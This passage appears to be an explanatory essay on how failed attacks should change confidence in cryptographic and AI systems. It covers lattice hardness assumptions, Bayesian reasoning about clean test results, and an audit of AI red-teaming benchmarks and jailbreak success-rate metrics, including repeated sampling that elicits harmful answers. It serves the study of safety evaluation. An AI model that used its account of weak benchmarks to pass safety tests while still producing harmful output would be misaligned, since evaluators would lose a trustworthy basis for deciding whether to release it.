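# How failed or flawed attacks should change confidence in a system's safety

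## What an attack tests and what a claim of safety rests on

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret and unaltered when other people can intercept it. A cryptosystem is a method for doing this, such as the one a browser uses to communicate with a bank, and cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptosystems. For most cryptosystems in use, nobody has an unconditional proof that breaking them must take a long time. People trust them because skilled attackers have tried to break them for years and failed. Developers of AI models rely on the same kind of evidence when they ask testers to make a model misbehave and then report how rarely the testers succeeded. In both fields, an attack is a procedure meant to show that a system lacks a safety or security property that someone claims it has. A failed attempt is an attack that someone tried without breaking the system.

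Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, gave the usual rule that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The two AI companies were announcing that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they were present during any earlier attacks the systems survived. A failed attack leaves a system unchanged, and how much it should change people's confidence in that system depends on what the attack tested.

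### Proofs that rest on an assumption

Security proofs in cryptography are typically conditional. A proof starts by supposing that somebody has a program that breaks the cryptosystem, then shows how to use that program to solve some well-studied mathematical problem. If the proof is right, anyone who can break the cryptosystem can also solve the problem. So if nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time, nobody can break the cryptosystem in a reasonable time either. The cryptosystem's security therefore depends on a hardness assumption, which is the unproved belief that the problem takes too long to solve.

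Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key encryption (the kind that lets strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key) have no fast solution. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether finding solutions to certain problems is much harder than checking them. People believe these problems are hard because many have looked for a fast method and nobody has published one. A security proof shows that breaking an encryption scheme would mean solving such a problem. Even if only a handful of people have attacked a new scheme, the failures of specialists who have worked on the underlying problem for decades then count in its favour too.

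### Lattices and learning with errors

The favourite problems for building encryption meant to withstand quantum computers concern lattices. A lattice is a grid of points that repeats regularly in every direction, like the corners of floor tiles, but those used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. A short list of arrows describes the whole grid, because following them in every combination from one point leads to all the others. If the arrows are long and nearly parallel, it is hard to tell from them which points lie close together. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (May 2024), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes the hard problem as finding the shortest distance at which a large, random-looking lattice repeats. Anyone can do this with two arrows on squared paper, but the known methods take far too long in several hundred dimensions.

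Most of the post-quantum algorithms chosen by NIST, the US standards institute, depend on a close relative called learning with errors, or LWE. Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, describes it as a noisy version of linear algebra. In school algebra, two equations are enough to find two unknowns. In LWE every equation is slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and arithmetic wraps round at 17 the way hours wrap round at 12. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which wraps to 7, but the published answer is 8. Four times the first plus the second is 17, which wraps to 0, but the published answer is 16, one step too low. An attacker sees the multipliers and the answers and does not know which way each answer is off. The school method, adding and subtracting multiples of equations until one unknown is left, adds and multiplies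 the errors as well, and with hundreds of unknowns they swamp everything. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{y} = A\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{e} \pmod q,$$

where $A$ is the public table of multipliers, $\mathbf{s}$ the secret, $\mathbf{e}$ the small errors and $q$ the number at which arithmetic wraps. The task is to recover $\mathbf{s}$ from $A$ and $\mathbf{y}$. The link to lattices is that the error-free answers $A\mathbf{s}$, taken over all possible secrets, form a grid, and $\mathbf{y}$ is a point just off it. Finding the secret means finding the nearest grid point.

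Oded Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, gave some theoretical evidence that the problem is hard. He proved that a method for solving random instances of LWE would, with the help of a quantum computer, also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. But the theorem applies only when the errors are large enough. Their width, in Smart's notation, must exceed $2\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of unknowns, which is about 55 for 768 unknowns. Smart puts the width at about 5 in Kyber, the scheme for agreeing on a secret key between two computers that NIST later standardised as ML-KEM. Dilithium, now the signature standard ML-DSA, doesn't meet the condition either. The theorem is therefore encouraging for the versions people actually use, but it doesn't cover them.

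Designers choose the sizes differently. They run a program called the lattice-estimator, which uses all known lattice algorithms to estimate how many operations an ordinary computer would need to break a proposed size. People usually consider the size secure if the result is above $2^{128}$, roughly a 3 followed by 38 zeros. This figure is based only on known attacks, so it is not a measured property of the cryptosystem and does not account for attacks nobody has thought of.

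In an unstructured lattice, the numbers in the table $A$ are all independent. In a structured lattice, a few numbers determine the rest by an algebraic rule, which makes the system faster and its keys smaller. In ML-KEM's middle size, 2,304 numbers determine all 589,824 entries of a 768 by 768 table. Within each block, every row is the row above shifted by one place, with a change of sign where a number wraps round the end. This regularity might also help an attacker. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that formed in November 2026 to assess new results, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that unstructured systems are less efficient but may offer fewer avenues for attack.

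Keegan Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks on lattice cryptography essentially ignore the structure of a structured lattice and treat it as generic. Much of the record behind ML-KEM therefore consists of failed attacks on the generic problem, which are evidence that the structured problem is hard only if the structure doesn't help an attacker.

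### Faster on paper and faster in practice

The computation an attack needs depends on the size of the key. An asymptotic attack is one whose computation grows more slowly than that of earlier methods as keys grow without limit. A concrete attack is one that is fast at the key sizes in use. An attack can easily be one without being the other. Suppose the old method needs $2^n$ steps for a key of size $n$ and a new one needs $n^{100}$. The new method would be a major theoretical advance, since it replaces exponential growth with polynomial growth, but at $n = 256$ it needs $2^{800}$ steps where the old one needs $2^{256}$. It becomes faster only when $n$ is close to 1,000, and by then both methods need more than $2^{990}$ steps.

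A real case from October 2026 is more extreme. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It held that every method of finding values that make a logical formula true must take at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. Then OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, including a computer-checked version, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. Stefan Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm only tries every possibility until a formula has $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm is therefore exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store.

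In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow pointed out that the results derived from the hypothesis are not false just because the hypothesis is. They have only lost their support. A cryptosystem whose hardness assumption fails asymptotically is in much the same position. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a system that depends on it, and that even a proof that P equals NP would matter only as far as the resulting methods were efficient. Cryptosystems usually have some safety margin as well. According to Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, cryptographers assume that breakthroughs will come, so they design algorithms conservatively.

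Smart contrasts two quantum attacks that pose very different threats. Shor's algorithm would break RSA, an older public-key system, with comparatively few operations once somebody builds a large enough quantum computer. Most people expect AES-128, a common cipher, to survive Grover's algorithm. That algorithm would cut the work of finding a key from $2^{128}$ operations to $2^{64}$, but running that many quantum operations is far beyond any feasible machine.

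Theoretical attacks are still not safe to ignore, because other researchers can quickly build on them. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation only a month after the original. A simpler method isn't necessarily faster, but if more people understand it, more people can try to improve it.

### Red teams and safety cases

A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The term started in military war games and spread to computer security and then to AI, where it usually means testers who try one strategy after another to get unwanted output from a model. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so a clean result applies only to the time and conditions of the test. People still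 tend to hear "we red-teamed the model" as an assurance of safety.

Those results often end up in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms long before anyone wrote one for an AI model. The main claim might be that releasing a certain chatbot will not give amateurs serious help with a biological weapon. It rests on smaller claims that would together make it true, perhaps that the model refuses dangerous requests and that users cannot talk it out of refusing. Each smaller claim rests on evidence. For the claim about users, the evidence is likely to be that a red team spent some number of hours trying and did not succeed.

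The case for a cryptosystem has the same structure. No outsider can read the messages, because anyone who could would also be able to solve the learning with errors (LWE) problem, and nobody has published a fast way to solve it. Both arguments ultimately rest on attackers having searched without success.

The AI version is weaker, though. Cryptographers have exact definitions of a break, whereas CSET says that what it means to "break" a model depends on context. AI also has no equivalent of the security proof to tie many systems to one shared problem, so failed attacks on last year's model provide little evidence about this year's. Changing the guardrails or the make-up of the team can also change the result. And AI companies publish little about their testing, while cryptanalysts mostly work in the open.

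CSET also holds that red-teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) seems to contradict this by arguing that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. The two claims can both be right, because a test does not change the strength of the system being tested, but a field that keeps testing and discards whatever breaks will have stronger systems over the years.

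### How an attack can end

Attacks do not simply work or fail. The possible outcomes, for a cryptosystem or an AI model, are these:

- The attack succeeds, and the system loses the claimed property in the form people use. One working attack is enough.
- The attack weakens the system without breaking it. The attack on HAWK in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) effectively halved the key strength of a proposed signature scheme that had come through two years of expert review.
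- The attack works only in theory. Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices, published on 30 November 2026, is faster only on paper, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, put it.
- The attack fails, and in many cases nobody outside the team ever hears of it.
- Someone announces the attack as working and others refute it, as happened within eight days to Yilei Chen's 2024 claim of a fast quantum attack on lattice problems.
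- Someone repairs the error, and the attack works after all.
- Everyone abandons the attack. Nobody has fixed it and nobody is known to be trying, which may mean that the idea is dead or only that it is neglected.
- A proof rules the attack out. Such a no-go result shows that a whole type of attack cannot work, whatever its details. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three researchers proved in August 2026 that Simon's algorithm itself could not work, so that no better analysis of it would help.

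An attack can move from one of these to another, sometimes within days, and one system can have several in its history.

A working attack shows that the system it breaks is unsafe. A no-go result rules out one type of attack but leaves the risk from other types unchanged. For outcomes between those two, people can disagree about whether confidence should rise or fall. A refuted claim of an attack might reassure people because experts looked hard and the system held, or it might worry them because someone found an approach that took experts to refute. Failed attempts seem more clearly reassuring. When AI models began to produce serious cryptanalysis in July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, hoped that the best case would be "real confidence" in the problems that cryptographers had chosen. But a failed attempt is very weak evidence of safety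 if the attacker never had much chance of success, and outsiders can seldom tell whether that was the case. That is presumably why CIRG asks AI companies to report the systems that resisted attack as well as the ones that did not, together with what they tried and how much effort went into each. The question is which of these outcomes should raise confidence in a system, which should lower it, and by how much.

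## How much a failed attempt should count, by probability theory

Probability theory determines exactly how much a failed attempt should count if someone can supply two numbers. The first, $p$, is the probability, before any attacks, that the system is breakable. The second, $q$, is the attack's detection power, the probability that a single attempt would succeed if the system is breakable.

Suppose $n$ attackers try independently and all fail. Each attempt on a breakable system misses with probability $1-q$, so the system survives all of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. An unbreakable system survives with probability 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each possibility by how probable it made the observed result. The probability that the system is breakable becomes

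$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + 1 - p}.$$

If $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, then $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.122, the numerator is $0.3 \times 0.122 = 0.036$, and the denominator is $0.036 + 0.7 = 0.736$. Twenty failures therefore cut the probability that the system is breakable from 30% to about 5%.

If $q$ is 0.01 instead, $0.99^{20}$ is about 0.818 and the answer is 26%, so the same 20 failures provide hardly any reassurance. It would take about 210 failures of this weaker attack to reach 5%, whereas three failures of an attack with an even chance of success would be enough. For small $q$ the answer depends almost entirely on the product $nq$, so halving the power has about the same effect as halving the count. Power matters more in practice because, although anyone can report a count, few people report power, and it can vary by a factor of thousands from one attack to another.

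The starting probability matters too. Someone who began 80% sure that the system was breakable would end at 33% after the same twenty failures with $q = 0.1$. Whatever the starting probability, the odds should be multiplied by the same likelihood ratio of 0.122, which is the probability of the failures if the system is breakable divided by their probability if it is not.

Usually nobody knows $q$. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. Putting the average, about 0.05, into the formula gives a 13% chance that the system is breakable. The correct answer is 19%, because twenty failures are also evidence that the attack was weak. If the system is breakable, the odds are now about 8 to 1 that $q$ is 0.001. A long run of failures by attackers of unknown skill should therefore count for less than their average skill would suggest.

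### Zero failures in many trials

The formula treats a system as either breakable or not. People who test software or AI models often want a rate instead, such as the fraction of harmful requests that a model will answer. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $r \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting any series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication.

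A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 requests could still have a harm rate as high as about 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, it would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

The 95% in the rule means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit. Getting a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed beforehand, and when there are no failures, the prior has a lot of influence on the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express no opinion can lead to conflicting results. After 520 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of one in 522, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice,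 gives one in 1,042. The paper recommends using whatever information one has, since it is "better to be candid than conservative".

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could establish about software with the strictest reliability requirements. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

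They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and represented ignorance by treating all rates as equally likely. If the software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least $t$ more hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million. Before the system could be given an even chance of lasting another billion hours, a tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy.

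An assessor can start with a more favourable opinion, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what someone would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the person gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

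They also looked for evidence to justify such a strong opinion and found that it was usually weak. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten met the requirement. With no other evidence, the chance that the eleventh will also meet it is 11/12. Even this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in a way that matters.

In a retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that fast computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about whether the test equipment is trustworthy and would detect a failure then become more important. They also objected to being cited for a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because they had proposed no such limit. A system may also be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Strigini (2025) noted in a workshop talk that scheduled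 air travel has been remarkably safe.

Twenty failed attacks counted for much more in the first example than a thousand hours do here because the example assumed that a system either falls to one attempt in ten or never falls. It left out systems with a flaw that attackers find once in a million attempts, and twenty failed attacks would do almost nothing to rule out such a flaw.

Good design practice and proofs are a different kind of evidence that can help. The 2011 retrospective argues that they support a "probability of perfection", the probability that software has no faults at all, more directly than they support any particular failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check a theory that derives cautious predictions of failure-free operation from this kind of confidence. A cryptographic security proof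 is likewise a reason to start with a low $p$.

### Attempts that fail together

Multiplying $1-q$ by itself $n$ times is correct only if every attempt has the same chance of success, however the others turned out. This is seldom true, because attackers read the same papers, use the same tools and get stuck at the same step. Shared methods and obstacles make a run of failures less informative than its length suggests. Learning from each failure can have the opposite effect, because it gives the attacker a better chance next time.

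Software engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes and one version could cover for another. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that experiments had found some improvement, though much less than independent failures would have produced. One reason was that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, a separately written version is more likely to fail on it too. Cryptanalysts who work separately may likewise all miss the same flaw because it is hard to find.

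Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which here runs from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together. A common correction replaces $n$ by an effective number of attempts,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this formula to AI models that try the same problem many times, treating the attempts as a cluster rather than as independent draws. The table below applies the formula to the twenty failures from the first example, with $p = 0.3$ and an average $q$ of 0.1. The last column instead uses a fuller calculation, in which all the attempts share one unknown $q$ drawn from a beta distribution with mean 0.1.

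| Correlation | Effective attempts | Probability of being breakable, using effective attempts | Probability of being breakable, fuller calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 26% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 28% |

The short formula is about the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a run of failed attempts, and here it is too pessimistic. Even in the fuller calculation, a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the remaining doubt.

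Correlations can be much higher than that when one AI model repeats a task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a 2025 paper on language models that rate the same items repeatedly, found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123. These figures may not carry over from ratings to attacks, but they are a good reason not to treat a thousand runs of one automated attacker as a thousand independent attempts. More runs also don't test the attack classes that nobody has tried.

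Clean tests can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a nuclear power plant's protection system that may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Their assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. If the assessor ignores this doubt, confidence climbs towards certainty as clean tests accumulate, but under the most pessimistic view that the doubt allows, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero.

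Even a good system with a small failure rate becomes less likely to survive as a run of independent tests grows extremely long. A bad system might survive any number of tests if they are all easy or if the equipment doesn't detect failures. A long enough clean record therefore starts to look like a sign of a faulty test. This can't happen in the simple Bayes formula, where an unbreakable system survives every test. Salako and Zhao's calculation assigns no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. In their preliminary results, allowing for that possibility brings the pessimistic assessment much closer to the usual one.

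### What a clean AI safety test can establish

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, often harmful requests, that testers give to a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that the value of a clean result depends on how common the harm is, and that a laboratory can calculate this value before running the test. Kaur disagrees with some people who concluded, after several papers criticised these benchmarks, that they were close to worthless.

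Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the riskier one, the model produces harmful outputs at some rate $p_u$. Under the safer one, it produces them at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio for $n$ clean, independent trials is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_u/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts, a clean result favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of almost 14 if $p_u$ is 1%, but by only 1.3 if $p_u$ is 0.1%.

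How large the factor should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Kaur sets the evidential standard at $\tau = 1/(L O_0)$, where $L$ is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and $O_0$ is the odds, before the test, that the model is the riskier kind. A clean result meets the standard if $\Lambda_0$ is no greater than $\tau$. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay needs a factor of 100. Kaur's figures for the number of clean prompts required are:

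| Factor in favour of safety | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% | Harm rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum. Below a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, no clean benchmark of that size can provide even a factor of 2, however varied the prompts are. Kaur says current evidence doesn't rule out that help with biological or nuclear weapons is this rare, but doesn't claim that it is. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. A stricter grader could also help by counting more borderline answers as harmful, which would raise the measured rate.

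The paper also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful output. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger at higher rates. This break-even rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, one harmful output favours the riskier hypothesis by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result favours the safer one by a factor of 1.3.

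This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a clean result and a single harmful output can both favour the safer hypothesis. In Kaur's main example, the riskier model has a 1% harm rate, and a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. But at that rate the riskier model should have produced about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one also favours the safer hypothesis. The same is true at any rate above about 0.27%. Below that, one harmful output favours the riskier hypothesis, and the clean result outweighs it only if the rate is above 0.13%.

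These comparisons also apply only to rates. A harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce it, and a clean benchmark of any size provides almost no evidence about whether it can.

The same method works for adaptive red-teaming, in which testers choose each prompt in response to earlier answers. Kaur uses $q_1$ for the probability that a whole campaign elicits harm from a risky model and $q_0$ for the same probability with an acceptable model. Each failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. The Bayes formula at the start of this section is the case where $q_0$ is zero. That suits cryptography, where nobody can break an unbreakable system, but not red-teaming, where testers can often get something objectionable out of a model that is acceptable overall.

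If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one failed campaign favours safety by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If $q_0$ is also 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence, even though the attack has a high success rate. These numbers are illustrative. To estimate $q_1$, testers need a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them.

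Kaur also warns against counting prompts as trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Treating the hundred prompts as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of up to a hundred.

### The audit of eight test suites

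Kaur then checked eight widely used suites against these requirements. The calculations use only each suite's size and an assumed harm rate, so they don't measure prompt quality. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight had the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a false clean result below 5%. At 0.1%, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, but the largest had 2,100. A model with that harm rate would pass AdvBench (520 prompts) 59% of the time and StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73% of the time.

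Detecting an improvement between two models is harder. At a harm rate of 1%, the suites' chance of detecting a 50% reduction ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur puts them on one scale because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model.

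Correlated prompts provide less evidence than independent ones, and benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 29% of the total. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent ones, which is enough for a factor of 2 at a 1% harm rate but far too few for a factor of 10.

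Published results rarely include the information needed for this correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases out of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report omitted how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive one answer at a time, so what matters to them is the share of answers that were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none with information about correlation.

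A large sample of unrepresentative prompts doesn't help either. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular suite, with 9,089 real queries and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent prompts from people trying to misuse a model.

### When success rates are comparable

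Red teams usually report an attack success rate, and readers use it to decide which of two models is safer or whether a new defence helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons often have no sound basis. They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the reported rates measure them accurately.

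One of their examples concerns jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an older method. Figures like these, called attack success rates, usually give the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had only one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

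Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling succeeds without a jailbreak. They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B a set of requests and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison of 17 methods had scored 88%, with a different grader. Failure rates are also hard to interpret without the number of tries per request, because "the attack failed on 90% of requests" could describe one try at each request or several hundred.

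Graders can also make equally safe models look different. If a grader recognises a fraction $\text{TPR}$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a fraction $\text{FPR}$ of the real failures as successes, then a true success rate of $\alpha$ will on average appear as

$$\text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model's answers. In one set of published results, the choice of grader also changed which of two real models appeared easier to attack. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while using ChatGPT as the grader gave 64% and 36%.

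Some of the requests are not harmful. One set of 160 supposedly prohibited requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A model that helps with the other nine gets a higher attack success rate without being any less safe.

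These problems persist. *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a November 2026 review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often adopt success criteria from earlier datasets or grading prompts without stating them. It also compared eight graders on identical outputs from two models. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success precisely and reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack. They do not extend their criticism to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour.

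## What can be inferred about attack classes nobody has tried

The Bayesian formula gives every attempt some chance of breaking a breakable system. That is wrong if the system is weak only against an attack class (a group of attacks that rest on the same basic idea) that nobody has tried. In that case, failed attacks from the known classes cannot reduce doubt about the system's safety below a certain level, however many there are.

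Take the 30% prior from before and suppose that half of it comes from untried classes. There is then a 15% chance that one of the known classes can break the system, a 15% chance that only an untried class can, and a 70% chance that nothing can. Twenty attempts then fail, each with detection power $q = 0.1$. A system that is weak against a known class would survive them with probability 0.122, so its 15% shrinks to $0.15 \times 0.122 = 0.018$. A system that is weak only against an untried class was certain to survive, and so was an unbreakable one, so the 0.15 and the 0.70 stay as they are. The probability that the system is breakable becomes

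$$\frac{0.018 + 0.15}{0.018 + 0.15 + 0.70} = 0.19.$$

The same twenty failures reduced the doubt to 5% when every weakness was within reach. If attacks kept failing indefinitely, the 0.018 would shrink to zero, but the doubt would still be $0.15/0.85$, or about 18%.

| | Before | After 20 failures | After endless failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known class can break it | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Only an untried class can | 15% | 17% | 18% |
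| Nothing can | 70% | 81% | 82% |

The probability in the middle row rises even though nobody has learned anything about the untried classes. The failed attacks removed most of the first possibility's probability, and the other two share what it lost in proportion to the probabilities they had before.

If untried classes account for a fraction $u$ of a prior $p$, the floor is $pu/(1-p+pu)$. With the same 30% prior, the floor is 4% if $u$ is a tenth and 28% if $u$ is nine tenths. Setting $u$ to a half was arbitrary, and we can't use the failed attacks to correct it, because they would look the same whatever $u$ was.

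The floor also depends on the attempts having no chance against the untried classes. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of turning up an attack of a new kind, if one exists. Twenty failures then leave a doubt of 17% instead of 19%, and about 140 reduce it to 5%. A long run of failures is therefore much more reassuring if people were looking for new ideas than if they were repeating old ones. It also matters how many new ideas are likely to exist, and the best-developed arguments about that come from the philosophy of science.

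### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

People usually trust a hardness assumption because the known methods of solving the problem have been ruled out. Philosophers call this eliminative inference. Konstantinou (2022), in the seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines it as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. It is reliable only if the list of competitors was complete. The handout quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who doubted that anyone could "dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable".

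Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, turned Duhem's doubt into a historical argument in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds particles that carry its traits to the next generation. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped them both. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, so nobody should believe that the best current theories of fundamental matters are even approximately true.

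An older argument, the pessimistic induction, holds that current theories are probably false because so many successful past ones were. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's version a red herring, but Magnus (2009) replied in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science* that it shows something deeper. Stanford's version is more useful for security because it concerns whether experts can list the possibilities. Sometimes they can't, as when an attack from an unexpected branch of mathematics broke SIKE, a proposed post-quantum scheme, in 2022.

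But the argument doesn't supply a value for $u$. Stanford's cases are theories that scientists later replaced, so they don't show how often an accepted theory survives. The stakes also differ, because an unconceived theory is a reason for doubt as soon as it fits the evidence as well as the accepted one, whereas an unconceived attack does no harm unless it works. There may be many unconceived attack classes that would all fail.

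Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* defends scientific theories against Stanford with a probabilistic analysis of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Dellsén argues that the probability that a theory has unconceived rivals depends on factors such as the structure of the scientific community and how long the theory has been around. If the same holds for attacks, failure to find a new class should be much stronger evidence that none exists after decades of work by a large and varied field than after three years of work by a dozen specialists who trained together.

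### The no-alternatives argument

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. Physicists had reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism since the 1980s. Because they had found no other way to account for the data, they were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would detect some version of the mechanism, though they did not particularly trust any one version.

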